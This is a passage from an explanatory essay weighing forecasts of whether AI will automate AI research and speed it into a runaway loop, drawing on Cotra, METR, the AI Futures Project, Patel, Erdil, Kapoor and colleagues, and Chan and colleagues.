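Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power isn't a severe bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power were 0.5, with equal weights, extra labour alone could at most double the pace of software progress, so a two-to-threefold speed-up would be at or above the limit. Either labour can replace computing power more easily than that, or METR has overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it.

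Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Suppose research moves at twice its old pace, so that a year's worth of progress takes six months. If the pace then doubles again, the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. All of these periods together add up to one year. If each doubling of the pace instead takes two years' worth of progress, they add up to two years. But if each doubling takes at least twice as much progress as the last, later doublings take at least as long as earlier ones, and the total time has no limit.

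About one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell these patterns apart, or to rule out the single jump in pace that nostalgebraist suggested.

The acceleration that Cotra describes can keep compounding only if AI takes over nearly all of the work that people still do with its help. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls an AI that could do this a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning roughly one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the forecasters expect such an AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Before METR's assessment, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029.

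The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his mind too. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include AI's rapid progress on problems with checkable answers. His argument also depends on AI replacing human researchers, and is strongest for the parts of AI research where a program can quickly test whether an idea worked.

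Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. In the first half of 2026, Todd reported Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's best guess for October was well above both.

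Even so, these forecasts were about teams of people and AI. They were too pessimistic, but that doesn't show that AI will soon replace the people. In a small survey for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts gave a median 20% chance that progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. Most still doubted this would happen when they imagined AI that could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%.

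### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the software loop is strong enough. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement with the same chips and roughly the same non-synthetic data. He gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too limited to justify more confidence. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts it above 50%.

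The estimate of r for chess programs, from a paper Erdil co-wrote, is below 1, which supports his caution. Even if r were slightly above 1, software would have to improve by an implausible amount before progress became ten times as fast. But the estimate for language models is 1.89, and language models are much closer to the systems that would do the research. If r is that high and labour and computing power are good substitutes, the loop could become very fast before it reached physical limits.

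Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. If he is right, better AI could keep helping people get more done for many years without replacing them, and growing supplies of chips could keep progress fast without a runaway loop. AI's help could keep growing under his view, as long as it grows too slowly to overcome the rising difficulty of research when the supply of chips is fixed.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focus on what happens outside AI companies. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

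They could be right even if k × r exceeds 1 inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve AI software, and these could improve quickly while broader, economically useful abilities improve much more slowly. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Much of that period came before the best current models, but the survey still shows how long useful technology can take to change ordinary firms.

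Kapoor and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't depend on whether AI replaces AI researchers. For most of the economy, it matters more whether people and organisations learn to use AI well. A hospital may have to change its staffing, records and legal responsibilities before a better diagnostic model helps many patients.

Chan and colleagues agree that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of even superhuman AI, but point out that this delay can make some dangers worse. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.
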